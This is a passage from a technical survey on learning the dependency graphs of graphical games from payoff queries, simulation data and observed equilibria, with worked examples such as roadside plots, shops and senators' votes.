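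Asking local people about each other doesn't fill the gaps. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, asked 4,554 people in 75 villages whether each of five randomly chosen pairs of households in their own village had financial, social or informational ties. 46% of respondents couldn't offer a guess, and the probability of a wrong answer rose by 10 percentage points with each extra step between the respondent and the pair. Many models suppose that players know the whole network, and Breza and colleagues show that the predictions of several such models change substantially if players know only part of it.

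Even a complete list of friendships is not a dependency graph, because a student's class rank depends on rivals the student would never name as friends, and some friends may have no effect on it.

### The cost of an extra edge and of a missing one

An extra edge leaves the game correct but makes one table longer by a factor of m. On the road with three kinds of building, one unnecessary neighbour increases an owner's table from 81 entries to 243. Adding ten doubtful neighbours to be safe would increase it from 81 to about 4.8 million. Extra edges can also make the graph harder to compute on. Joining the two ends of a chain creates a cycle and raises the treewidth from 1 to 2, so TreeNash no longer applies directly.

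A missing edge makes some payoffs wrong, since one entry in the table has to cover situations in which the player's true payoffs differ. To see what this does to an equilibrium, suppose that every payoff in the analyst's model is within δ of the true one, for every player and every profile. An expected payoff is an average of payoffs, so it is also within δ of its true value. Let s be an ε-Nash equilibrium of the model, and let b be any action that player i might switch to. While the others keep to s,

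true payoff from b ≤ model payoff from b + δ

≤ model payoff from i's strategy in s + ε + δ

≤ true payoff from i's strategy in s + ε + 2δ.

The first and last steps hold because the model is accurate to within δ, and the middle step holds because s is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the model. So s is an (ε + 2δ)-Nash equilibrium of the true game. The factor of 2 is necessary because the model's payoff for the player's current action can be δ too high while its payoff for the alternative is δ too low. If two actions each have payoff ½ in the model but true payoffs of ½ − δ and ½ + δ, a player who chooses the first has no regret in the model and a regret of 2δ in the true game.

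By the same argument, every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the model, so an analyst who wants to be sure of including the true equilibria has to look for the model's approximate equilibria too.

The bound requires the model to be accurate at every profile, so a low average error can be very misleading. In the contract that takes effect only if all ten partners sign, a model that leaves one partner out of another's table can be right in 511 of the 512 combinations of the other nine partners' choices and still miss the whole value of the contract in the remaining one. Ruling out such exceptions can take an exponential number of payoff observations. For a particular profile s, however, the proof uses only the payoffs at s and those after one player switches away from it.

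### Measuring how much one player matters

To apply the bound to a single missing edge, we define player j's influence on player i as the largest change in i's payoff that j can cause by switching actions while everyone else, including i, keeps the same action. This influence is zero exactly when the dependency graph has no edge from j to i.

Suppose an analyst leaves j out of i's table. For each combination of the remaining players' actions, i's true payoff can still vary by up to j's influence, depending on what j does. If the analyst enters the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, the error is at most half the influence. Setting δ to half the influence in the bound above shows that leaving j out adds at most j's influence to i's regret. If the analyst instead enters the payoffs for one particular action of j's, the error can be as large as the influence, and the bound on the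 added regret doubles.

For the northern owner in the earlier table, the southern neighbour's influence is 3, because a factory there can reduce the value of houses from 4 to 1. Without that neighbour, the midpoints are as follows.

| Across the road | Payoff from houses | Payoff from a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 2.5 | 2 |
| Factory | 0.5 | 2 |

Under the model, houses are the best choice whenever there are houses across the road. If the southern neighbour has built a factory, houses yield 1 and a factory would yield 2, so the owner's regret is 1. That is less than the limit of 3, partly because the neighbour's choice affects the payoff from houses but not from a factory. When another player's choice changes all of i's payoffs by the same amount, as with the malls that raise the value of every plot, leaving that player out adds no regret, however large the influence.

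### Many small influences

If an analyst leaves out several players, the added regret is at most the sum of their influences. Changing those players' actions one at a time changes i's payoff by at most one player's influence at each step, so changing them all changes the payoff by at most the sum.

This total can be large even if every part of it is small. A hundred ignored players with an influence of 0.01 each can together change a payoff by 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that is the entire range, and the bound guarantees nothing. For example, each of 600 cars on a road might delay a driver by a second, so leaving one car out of the driver's payoff table makes little difference, but leaving them all out omits a ten-minute delay.

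Li and Wellman (2020), in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, list financial markets, advertising auctions and road traffic among systems with thousands or millions of participants that people would like to analyse as games. They add that useful structure in such games is generally not given and will not hold exactly. In markets and traffic, a sparse graph is a poor approximation because each player's payoff depends on a total to which everyone contributes a little. Descriptions that count how many players choose each action suit these games better.

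One could keep the sparse graph and add a constant to each table for the average combined effect of everyone else, but the right constant depends on how those players behave, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. If the average were known, it could represent their effect well. For example, if a hundred players randomise independently, each with an influence of 0.01 that adds to the others, their combined effect has a standard deviation of at most 0.05.

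### Low regret and wrong predictions

These bounds limit regret, but not the distance between the model's equilibrium and what the players actually do.

Suppose twenty shops on a street each decide whether to open on Sundays. Each shop after the first gets 1 for doing the same as the shop before it and 0 otherwise. The first shop gets 0.01 if it stays closed, and a further 0.02 if it does the same as a café round the corner. The café always opens, because it gets 1 for opening whatever anyone else does. The first shop gets 0.02 from opening and 0.01 from staying closed, so it opens. The second shop copies the first, the third copies the second, and the only equilibrium is for all twenty to open.

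Now suppose the analyst overlooks the café. Its influence on the first shop is only 0.02, and the midpoint rule replaces the reward for matching it with a constant 0.01. In the model, the first shop gets 0.02 from staying closed and 0.01 from opening, so it stays closed, and all the others copy it. This is the model's only equilibrium, and it gives the wrong action for every shop. Yet the equilibrium's regret in the true game is just 0.01, because only the first shop could gain by changing its action alone.

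Ignoring only very weak edges doesn't solve the problem. If the first shop's rewards were 0.0001 and 0.0002, the prediction would still be wrong for all twenty shops, and the regret would be smaller. Whether the error matters depends on how the analyst uses the model. If the first shop's owner doesn't care about a gain of 0.01, the shops may well all stay closed, as the analyst predicted. If the owner does care and opens, the second shop loses 1 by staying closed, so it has a strong reason to open, and the change spreads down the street.

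### Influence that fades with distance

The shops pass on a change at full strength. In some games each player passes on only part of it, so an error in the graph has little effect far away. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2026) gives a condition for this in games where actions are numbers, such as how many hours to open, or sequences of decisions over time. Each player's payoff depends on their own action, the average of their neighbours' actions and a term for their individual circumstances.

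The condition compares γ, which measures how sharply a player's payoff curves downward on either side of the best action, with ℓ, which measures how strongly the neighbours' average changes the player's incentive to raise or lower their own action. If the average changes by 1, the player's best response changes by at most ρ = ℓ/γ, and the condition is that ρ is less than 1. For example, if a shop's best choice is half its neighbours' average opening hours plus a constant specific to that shop, then it opens one hour longer when its neighbours open two hours longer on average, so ρ is ½.

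Suppose all players start from arbitrary actions and repeatedly switch to their best responses. In each round, the largest distance between anyone's action and the equilibrium shrinks to at most ρ times its previous size, so the actions converge to the only equilibrium. Each best response depends only on neighbors' actions, so after k rounds a player's action can depend only on players at most k steps away. Neuman and Tuschmann use this to show that ignoring everyone more than k steps from a player changes that player's computed equilibrium action by at most 2ρ^k·M, where M is the largest size an action can have.

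With M = 1 and ρ = ½, looking 8 steps out gives an error below 0.01. With ρ = 0.9, the same accuracy takes 51 steps, which may cover most of the graph. Neuman and Tuschmann also show that an analyst who knows what the players on the boundary of a region do in equilibrium can compute the equilibrium inside the region exactly, without knowing the connections outside it.

The same condition limits the error that a wrong edge can cause. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, ρ is ½, and an analyst overlooks the edge between two players who have four neighbours each. Dropping one of the four changes a player's average by at most ½, and therefore the best response by at most ¼. Let E be the largest error in any player's predicted action. Each of the two players has an error of at most ¼ from the missing edge plus half the average error of their neighbours. E is therefore at most ¼ + E/2, so it is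 at most ½. Every other player's error is at most half the average error of their neighbours. The bound on the error therefore halves with each step away from the missing edge, and five steps away it is 1/64.

The game between shops deciding whether to open on Sundays doesn't satisfy the condition, and neither does any other game in which players randomise over a finite list of actions. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is linear in the player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature and γ is zero. A nearly indifferent player can then switch completely in response to a tiny change, as the first shop does when the analyst leaves out the café.

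## Finding the graph by sampling payoffs

Analysts who can measure payoffs directly don't have to rely on maps or friendship surveys. A traffic simulator, for example, takes a route for every driver and returns every driver's journey time. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues, 2013) calls this a payoff query, in which the analyst chooses one profile and learns every player's payoff. The aim is to find the graph and fill in the local payoff tables with far fewer queries than there are profiles.

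### Why a sample can't prove that a graph is sparse

Two queries can be enough to establish an edge, but ruling one out can require querying every profile. Suppose player i's payoff is 0 at every profile queried so far, and only one profile remains. If the payoff there is also 0, i has no neighbours. If it is 1, i has n − 1 neighbours, because a change of action by any other player lowers i's payoff from 1 to 0.

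The same problem arises whatever the payoffs are. If j is not a neighbour of i, no switch by j ever changes i's payoff. But if even one profile is unobserved, i's payoff there might differ from i's payoff after j switches, which would make j a neighbour. Ruling out a single edge therefore takes all m^n queries, which is enough to fill in the normal form that the graph was meant to replace. Random sampling doesn't avoid this problem. In a game with 30 players and two actions each, if only one profile reveals that i's payoff depends on j, a million random profiles have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

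An analyst who knows nothing about the structure also can't count on saving queries by skipping the graph and looking for an equilibrium directly. Babichenko showed in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) that finding a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many queries, even with two actions per player and a constant ε. Others later extended the result to ordinary ε-Nash equilibria.

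### What a limit on the number of neighbours buys

Fearnley and colleagues give a simple algorithm for the case where the analyst knows in advance that no player has more than d neighbours.

1. Pick a default action for every player.
2. Query every profile in which at most d + 1 players depart from their defaults.
3. Draw an edge from j to i whenever two of these profiles differ only in j's action and give i different payoffs.
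4. For each combination of actions by i and i's neighbours, copy i's payoff from the profile in which they play that combination and everyone else plays the default.

Every edge the algorithm draws is real, because the two profiles that produced it satisfy the definition of an edge. The algorithm also finds every edge. If j is a neighbour of i, there are two profiles that differ only in j's action and give i different payoffs. Switching everyone except i and i's neighbours to the default in both profiles doesn't affect i's payoffs, so they still differ. At most d + 1 players now depart from the default (i and at most d neighbours), so the algorithm has queried both profiles. For the same reason, it has also queried the profiles needed in the fourth step.

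The number of queries is

sum over k from 0 to d + 1 of (number of ways to choose k of the n players) · (m − 1)^k.

With 20 players, two actions and d = 3, this is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196, compared with 1,048,576 profiles. On the road with 20 owners and three kinds of building, it is 87,441, compared with about 3.5 billion.

For a fixed d, the number of queries grows polynomially, roughly as n^(d+1). With two actions per player and d = 3, a game with 100 players takes about 4.1 million queries, and one with 1,000 players takes about 42 billion. Fearnley and colleagues call their method brute force because it learns the entire payoff function.

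Much shorter lists of queries exist. In *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Costa (2017) studied functions of n yes-or-no variables that depend on at most k of them. With two actions per player, a payoff is such a function with k = d + 1, counting the player's own action. Their results cover functions with values 0 or 1, but the argument uses only whether two values are equal, so it also works for payoffs. They show that a suitable list of 2k·2^(k+1)·ln(2n) profiles, rounded up, is enough. For d = 3, that is 945 queries with 20 players and 1,357 with 100. One list serves all the players because each query returns everyone's payoff.

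To find the graph, the analyst tests every set of at most d possible neighbours for each player i. A set fails if two queried profiles agree on the actions of i and everyone in the set but give i different payoffs. With such a list of profiles, every set that omits a true neighbour is certain to fail, so the smallest set that passes is i's neighbourhood. With 20 players and d = 3, there are 1,160 sets to test for each player. By the same argument, 1,166 profiles drawn at random are enough with probability at least 99.9%.

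The number of queries can't be reduced much further. If some combination of actions by some k players never appears in the list, and every observed payoff is 0, the payoff might still be 1 exactly when that combination occurs. A list that includes every combination for every set of k players must have length at least order 2^k·log n.

### When the limit is wrong or the payoffs are noisy

All of these methods depend on the limit on neighbours being correct, and an incorrect limit may go unnoticed. Suppose an analyst studies the contract that takes effect only if all ten partners sign, assumes that d = 3, and makes refusing the default. The algorithm queries 386 profiles, each with at most four signatures. The contract never takes effect in any of them, so the algorithm draws no edges and the data don't contradict the result. If signing were the default instead, the first few queries would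 reveal that each partner has nine neighbours. The analyst can't know beforehand which default will expose the mistake.

Even with the correct graph, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. The difficulty is the computation rather than the number of queries. As *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* notes, Goldberg and Roth proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an approximate well-supported equilibrium in any family of games with a concise description. Their bound does not cover the computation between queries.

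Finally, the algorithm of Fearnley and colleagues needs exact payoffs. A simulator with random traffic gives slightly different payoffs on each run, so almost every pair of profiles would seem to reveal an edge. The analyst could average repeated runs and ignore small differences. If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 5,000 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02, so a real difference of 0.1 is easy to detect. All 6,196 profiles would take about 31 million runs, and the method would still miss influences much smaller than 0.1.

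### Fitting a graph to incomplete data

Duong, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Graphical Game Models*, start from a fixed set of observed profiles and payoffs, possibly noisy, and look for the graph that fits them best. Let J be the set of players whom the model treats as i's neighbours, and let û_i(a_i, a_J) be the payoff in the model's local table. The true loss is the expected squared error,

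L_i(J) = E[(u_i(a) − û_i(a_i, a_J))²],

where the profile a comes from some fixed distribution. In their experiments all profiles are equally likely. The analyst can't calculate the true loss without knowing the game, so the algorithms minimise the empirical loss, which is the average squared error over the observed profiles. Each entry in the model's table is the average of the payoffs observed at the profiles that match it.

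The northern owner's payoffs from houses were 4, 1, 1 and 0, depending on the two neighbours. Suppose the analyst has observed each of these four cases once.

| Neighbours in the model | Observed payoffs, grouped by table entry | Table entries | Empirical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Across the road | 4, 1 and 1, 0 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Both | 4 and 1 and 1 and 0 | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

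Adding a neighbour never raises the empirical loss. It splits each group of payoffs into smaller groups. Keeping the old average for the smaller groups would leave the loss unchanged, and each smaller group's own average minimizes its total squared error.

The complete graph therefore always minimises the empirical loss. With 50 observed profiles and no limit on neighbours, each profile gets its own table entry, so the loss is zero, but the model cannot predict payoffs for any other profile. If the data contain every profile without noise, adding a false neighbour does not change the loss. With noise or missing profiles, it nearly always lowers the loss slightly by chance. Duong and colleagues therefore limit the number of neighbours each player can have. Since the graph is directed, the search can then treat each player separately.

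Their branch-and-bound search finds the neighbourhood with the lowest empirical loss. It considers the other players one at a time and branches on whether each is a neighbour, leaving the rest undecided. Including all the undecided players gives a lower bound on the branch's best loss, and leaving them all out gives an upper bound. The search tightens both bounds using the limit on neighbours, and abandons a branch when its lower bound is higher than another branch's upper bound.

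The simpler greedy search adds whichever player lowers the loss most, repeats until it reaches the limit, and never removes anyone. Duong and colleagues argue that with complete, exact data it picks only true neighbours until none remain. This holds only if some remaining true neighbour lowers the loss when added alone. Suppose i gets 1 if two neighbours choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Knowing one neighbour's action doesn't help predict whether the two match, so adding either alone leaves the loss at ¼, as adding a non-neighbour would. Adding both lowers it to zero, which branch-and-bound would discover. The experiments drew payoffs at random, so ties like this almost never occurred.

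They also tried two versions of simulated annealing, which changes one edge at a time and sometimes accepts a worse graph to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

### How well the searches did

Duong and colleagues measured success in three ways. The first is the true loss, which they consider perhaps the least important because analysts usually want the graph or the equilibria. The second is the share of true edges that the learned graph contains. It doesn't penalise false edges, so a complete graph would score 100%. The third is the average regret, in the true game, of the learned game's pure equilibria, or of its lowest-regret profiles if it has no pure equilibrium.

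The test games had two actions per player and came in three types: ten players on a random graph with half of all possible edges, 13 players on a tree, and ten players on a star. There were 25 games of each type.

When the data included exact payoffs for every profile, the greedy search was much faster than branch-and-bound and almost as good on all three measures, for both trees and random graphs. Results for stars resembled those for trees. On undirected graphs with five players, the greedy search found fewer of the true edges than branch-and-bound but came close overall.

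Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the payoffs in the tree games didn't change the ranking, even though the payoffs lay between 0 and 1. This is probably because there was enough data to average out most of the noise. A game with 13 players has 8,192 profiles, and the table for a player with four neighbours has 32 entries, so each entry is the average of 256 observations, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.06.

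With only 50 profiles, branch-and-bound did substantially better than the greedy search on every measure and took about as long. With so few profiles, a table with four neighbours has fewer than two observations per entry, so false neighbours often appear to help, and the greedy search can't undo an early mistake. All of these games were small enough to list in full, so the true loss could be calculated.

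### Sampling where the equilibrium seems to be

Li and Wellman designed G3L, short for Greedy Graphical Game Learning, for games with 100 or more players, where the simulator can run only a tiny fraction of the profiles. It alternates between learning a game and solving it.

1. Start with an arbitrary guess at the equilibrium.
2. Run the simulator on profiles drawn from around the current guess and add the results to the data.
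3. For each player, start with no neighbours. Repeatedly add or remove whichever single neighbour lowers the empirical loss most, without exceeding a size limit, until no change helps.
4. Fill each entry of the local table with the average of the matching payoffs. If no observed profile matches, use the player's average payoff from that action.
5. Find an equilibrium of the learned game with the continuation method of Blum and colleagues. This is the new guess.
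6. Return to the second step unless the guess is close enough to an equilibrium.

Unlike the greedy search of Duong and colleagues, G3L can remove a neighbour it added earlier. Sampling near the currently predicted equilibrium also helps with players left out of a table, because the table's averages then roughly reflect how those players behave there. The sample must still include enough departures from the predicted equilibrium to estimate the payoffs of actions that are rarely played in it.

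Li and Wellman tested G3L on a version of the biased voting game in which payoffs are local. A player who votes for a party gets a preference score for that party multiplied by the share of neighbours who vote for it. The graphs were random, with about five neighbours per player, and each payoff had noise with standard deviation 0.22. In the first test, G3L got 1,000 queries and a single round of learning. They compared it with iterated best response using the same number of queries. In that method, randomly chosen players switch one at a time to their best response.

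| Players | Actions | G3L: regret (total over players) | Iterated best response: regret (total) | Share of true edges G3L found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.165 (0.337) | 0.315 (0.797) | 0.907 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.298 (1.447) | 0.513 (1.601) | 0.698 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.075 (0.207) | 0.661 (5.178) | 0.915 |

These are averages over 20 runs. G3L had lower regret in every game. With three actions, however, the total regret of all 100 players was almost as high as under iterated best response, so G3L's advantage there was mainly lower regret for the worst-off player.

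In a second test, with 100 players and two actions, G3L added 100 queries per round. It did better than iterated best response from the first round on, and its regret and share of true edges improved over the rounds.

### The limit on neighbourhood size

The share of true edges fell from 0.907 to 0.698 when the game had three actions. Li and Wellman had lowered the limit on neighbourhood size, counting the player, from six to four to keep the local tables small enough for the continuation method. With three actions, this cuts the largest possible table from 729 entries to 81.

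The lower limit of four accounts for most of the missing edges, because it allows each player at most three neighbours and the players had five on average. On random graphs of this kind, even a perfect search could find only about 70% of the edges under a limit of four and about 90% under a limit of six. G3L came close to both figures, so more data would not have improved the graph much.

A higher limit also requires more data. With 1,000 observations, a table of 81 entries has about 12 observations per entry, but a table of 729 has fewer than two. In a separate experiment on a random graphical game, Li and Wellman compared limits of three, five, seven and nine. Larger limits allowed a richer model but needed more data before their predictions improved. The best limit therefore depends on the number of queries the analyst can make as well as on the true graph, and Li and Wellman identify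 managing this trade-off as a way to improve G3L.

### Symmetry instead of a graph

The same paper has a second algorithm, K-Roles, which groups players into roles by clustering those whose estimated payoffs from each action are similar. It ignores who is connected to whom and predicts a player's payoff from how many players in each role choose each action. A game of traders and investors might fit this model even if everyone affects everyone else.

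To compare G3L and K-Roles, Li and Wellman used a game in which 100 players each choose a level of criminal activity: 0, 0.5 or 1. Each player's crime competes with everyone else's (a symmetric effect), but a player also benefits from crime by neighbours (a local effect). A parameter controls the weight of the local effect. G3L found better solutions than K-Roles when the local effect dominated, and worse ones when the symmetric effect dominated.

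K-Roles also did nearly as well as G3L when the game was close to purely graphical. Li and Wellman conclude that symmetry can arise from sparsity. One possible reason is that a player's neighbours in a random network are much like any other players, so the behaviour of the whole population roughly predicts theirs. K-Roles reached low regret without a graph, so low regret doesn't show that a learned graph is right.

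### How a small average error can hide a large one

The empirical loss is an average over profiles, but an equilibrium may fall on the few profiles where the model is badly wrong. Suppose ten people decide whether to log in to a server. Each person who logs in gets 1, unless all ten log in, which crashes the server and gives everyone 0. Anyone who stays off gets 0.5.

Suppose the analyst observes all 1,024 profiles without noise and allows each player three neighbours. When a player and those three neighbours all log in, the other six also log in in one profile out of 64, so the learned payoff for logging in is 63/64, or about 0.98. The average squared error is less than 0.001. Yet the learned game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone logs in, and in the true game this crashes the server. Each player then gets 0 and has a regret of 0.5, the payoff from staying off.

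If all profiles are equally likely and the loss is L, the error at a single profile can be as large as √(L·m^n). With 1,024 profiles, a loss of 0.001 allows an error of about 1. With 30 players who have two actions each, a loss of one in a billion allows about the same error.

The analyst can catch this kind of failure by checking the regret of a pure profile. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* points out that this takes only n(m − 1) + 1 queries, which is 11 for the server. G3L does something similar by sampling around its latest guess, so its next round of data would include the crash.

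This check can't reveal an equilibrium that the search never came near. In the contract game, suppose that refusing has a slightly higher payoff than signing a contract that doesn't take effect. Everyone refusing is then an equilibrium with zero regret, and samples near it would never show that everyone signing is a much better equilibrium.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, set a stricter target by sampling until, with high probability, every estimated payoff is close to the true one. The equilibria of the true game are then approximate equilibria of the estimated game, and vice versa, as with the (ε + 2δ) bound. The simplest statistical guarantee of this kind becomes impractical as the game grows, so they also use a measure of the game's complexity to reduce the data needed.

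Another option is to judge an edge by its effect on decisions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) do this in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs* for teams of cooperating agents that learn pairwise payoffs. They remove an edge if its payoffs vary little, and prove that the smaller the variance, the less likely the removal is to change the team's actions.

### Recent work on unknown graphs

Much of the recent progress comes from a related problem with no strategic players. A single decision-maker, such as an online shop, sets a discount for each of n goods and sees the revenue from each. A discount on one good affects sales of a few others. The shop chooses a profile and observes every payoff, so it faces the same task of finding the graph.

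Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference*, solve it with random profiles and a regression that pools all the data. With two actions, coded as +1 and −1, any payoff function is a sum of products of the players' actions, each with its own coefficient. If x and y are +1 when the northern owner's neighbours build houses and −1 when they build factories, the payoff from houses is

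1.5 + x + y + xy/2.

Any product that involves a player outside the neighbourhood has a coefficient of zero, so an edge shows up as a non-zero coefficient. The algorithm finds the few non-zero coefficients with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most small coefficients to zero.

Some edges are hard to detect because their coefficients are so small. If the contract is worth 1 to a partner when all ten sign and 0 otherwise, its value is a sum of 1,024 products, each with a coefficient of 1/1,024. With noise of standard deviation 1, it takes about a million random profiles to reduce the standard error of an estimated coefficient to the size of the coefficient itself.

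Agarwal and colleagues compare the revenue a shop loses while learning when it knows the graph and when it doesn't. If each good's revenue depends on at most s goods, including itself, their bound on this loss grows with the cube root of n when the graph is unknown and with the cube root of s when it is known. For 100 goods and s = 4, the ratio of these cube roots is about 3. In simulations with five to ten goods, both versions of their method lost less revenue than a standard method that treats every profile as a separate option, and the version that knew the graph did better. The regression has 2^n possible terms, so for larger problems they suggest including only products of a few actions.

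*Learning to target with network interference* (2026) gives sharper bounds for the simpler case in which effects add up, and compares learners with different amounts of information about the network.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) states that a learner can recover an unknown dependency graph if every real dependence has some minimum strength and the observed situations are varied enough. Until it recovers the graph, the learner can safely use one with extra edges, though less efficiently. The recovery guarantee is theoretical, and the paper leaves practical algorithms and experiments to future work.

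Research on learning games from simulators has also used symmetry. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes neural networks that predict a player's payoff from each action in a symmetric game. It also describes networks that learn a family of related games together, which takes less data than learning each game separately.

All these methods need reported payoffs, which a simulator can provide but real shop owners and voters generally don't. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that an outsider can still recover the payoffs of players who learn from repeated play, by offering them payments and signals and watching how their choices change. The method is for games in normal form, and the outsider must see each player's full mixed strategy in every round.

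## Inferring the graph from observed equilibrium choices

When nobody reports payoffs, the only data may be a public record of what people did, such as how each senator voted. An analyst must then assume that the choices were mostly in equilibrium and look for a game that would make them so. This can reveal the game's equilibria but in general not its graph, however long the record is.

### Linear influence games

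Honorio and Ortiz use linear influence games, which Irfan and Ortiz introduced to study influence in large networks. Each player chooses −1 or +1, which could stand for voting no or yes. Player i has an influence weight w_ij for every other player j and a threshold b_i, and the payoff is

u_i(a) = a_i · (sum over j of w_ij·a_j − b_i).

The best response is +1 if the expression in brackets is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the player is indifferent if it is zero. Player i has a reason to match j if w_ij is positive and to differ from j if it is negative. The dependency graph has an edge from j to i exactly when w_ij is not zero.

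For example, a senator with weights of 1 on two colleagues and a threshold of 1 votes yes only if both colleagues do. The northern owner on the road follows the same rule in choosing houses, although that owner's payoffs are not linear. However, no choice of weights describes a player who picks +1 exactly when two neighbours make the same choice.

These games are polymatrix games with two actions. A game with 100 players takes at most 10,000 numbers to describe, even if everyone affects everyone else.

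### Scoring a game by its equilibria

If every weight and threshold is zero, every payoff is zero and all 2^n profiles are equilibria. This game fits any data and predicts nothing, so an analyst who required only that the observed profiles be equilibria could always choose it.

Honorio and Ortiz avoid this by modelling how a game produces data. With probability q, an observation is one of the game's E pure equilibria, each equally likely. Otherwise it is one of the remaining profiles, again each equally likely. The probability of observing a profile is therefore

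q/E if it is an equilibrium, and (1 − q)/(2^n − E) if it is not.

Each extra equilibrium now makes the others less probable, because q is divided among all of them. Honorio and Ortiz also require q to be larger than E/2^n, which makes every equilibrium more likely than any non-equilibrium profile. With unlimited data, the equilibria would be the most frequent profiles.

To compare games, let r be the share of observed profiles that are equilibria of the game, and let f = E/2^n be the share of all possible profiles that are. The average log-likelihood per observation, measured in bits, is

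D(r, f) − D(r, q) − n,

where D(r, f) = r·log₂(r/f) + (1 − r)·log₂((1 − r)/(1 − f)). This quantity is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

The first term is large when the game's equilibria cover much of the data but few of the possible profiles. The middle term is the penalty for choosing the wrong noise level, and it is zero when q equals r. If every observation is an equilibrium, Honorio and Ortiz set q slightly below 1, which leaves a small penalty. The last term, −n, is the score of a model in which all profiles are equally likely.

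Suppose three senators vote on 20 bills. They all vote yes on nine and all vote no on another nine. On the other two, the third senator votes against the first two, once with a no and once with a yes. The table compares four games by their gain over the model in which all profiles are equally likely.

| Game | Equilibria | r | f | Gain in bits per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers yes, whatever the others do | 1 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.46 |
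| Everyone wants to match the others | 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| The first two want to match each other, and the third is indifferent | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Nobody cares about anything | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All 20 votes are equilibria in the third game, but it scores lower than the second because it has twice as many equilibria and the increase accounts for only two stray votes.

If the analyst allowed every possible game, the best-scoring game would be one whose equilibria were the most frequent profiles in the data. Adding an unobserved profile would raise f without raising r, so the best-scoring game would have no equilibria outside the data. Linear influence games are less prone to this because they can't produce every set of equilibria. With four players, they can produce 23,706 of the 65,536 possible sets.

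### Fitting large games

Calculating this score for a large game is impractical in general, because counting the equilibria of a linear influence game is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Honorio and Ortiz therefore drop f from the calculation, which they justify by showing that f is usually tiny. For example, if each player's weights and threshold are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected value of f is at most (3/4)^n, or about 0.3% for 20 players.

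Without f, the method would again select the game in which every player is always indifferent. To prevent this, it replaces the yes-or-no test for a best response with a smooth penalty, log(1 + e^(−u_i)). An indifferent player has a penalty of log 2, and a positive payoff lowers it. Minimising the penalty for each player separately is the same as using logistic regression to predict that player's action from everyone else's. A second version fits all the players together, using the penalty log(1 + sum over i of e^(−u_i)) for each observed profile. Both versions add a term proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the Lasso, to keep the graph sparse.

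### Three graphs with the same equilibria

Honorio and Ortiz give three games, each with three players and all thresholds zero, that no amount of data from their model can distinguish.

| Graph | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Payoff of player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | ½·a_2·a_1 | a_3·a_2 |
| Star | 0 | 2·a_2·a_1 | a_3·a_1 |
| Complete | a_1·(a_2 + a_3) | a_2·(a_1 + a_3) | a_3·(a_1 + a_2) |

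In the chain, player 1 is indifferent between the two actions. Player 2 gets ½ for matching player 1 and −½ otherwise, so player 2 copies player 1, and player 3 then copies player 2. The equilibria are (−1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1).

In the star, player 1 is again indifferent, and players 2 and 3 both copy player 1. This gives the same two equilibria.

In the complete graph, everyone gets 2 when all three agree, and anyone who switched would get −2, so both unanimous profiles are equilibria. In any other profile, one player disagrees with the other two, gets −2, and would get 2 by switching, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

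The probability of a data set depends only on q and the set of equilibria. Any given data set is therefore equally likely under all three games, so the graph cannot be identified from pure equilibria. This doesn't depend on the noise model. If each observation were instead an equilibrium in which some players' actions had flipped at random, the three games would still produce the same distribution of data.

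Different graphs can have the same pure equilibria even when player 1 is not indifferent. If players 1 and 2 copy each other, the pure equilibria are the same whichever of them player 3 copies, and no player is indifferent at either equilibrium. The star and the chain do have different mixed equilibria. If player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 chooses +1, player 3 can choose −1 in the star but not in the chain. Honorio and Ortiz leave mixed equilibria aside, partly because the data contain only actions, not the probabilities behind them.

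The graph matters when someone intervenes. If an outsider forces player 2 to choose +1, player 3 must also choose +1 in the chain, but players 1 and 3 can both stay at −1 in the star and the complete graph. An analyst who knows only the original equilibria can't predict which will happen.

### Choosing the sparsest graph

When several games fit equally well, Honorio and Ortiz prefer the one with the fewest edges because a sparse graph is easier to study and tends to make later calculations faster. They also appeal to the principle of choosing the simplest of equally good models. None of these reasons makes the sparse graph more likely to be the true one. If the data came from the complete graph, choosing the chain would leave out four of its six edges.

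The preference for sparse graphs doesn't even pick out a single graph. With three players, the sparsest games whose only equilibria are the two unanimous profiles have two edges, and there are nine such graphs. In each, one player copies nobody, each of the others copies one player, and following the copying from any player leads to the one who copies nobody. With ten players, there are a billion.

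The regressions also don't necessarily find the sparsest graph. With unlimited data from any of the three games above, the observed frequencies are symmetric across the three players. Each regression has a unique solution, so it gives the other two players equal weights. The result is the complete graph or, if the penalty on the weights is high enough, a graph with no edges. The method never returns the chain or the star, even when one of them generated the data.

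### Tests on synthetic games

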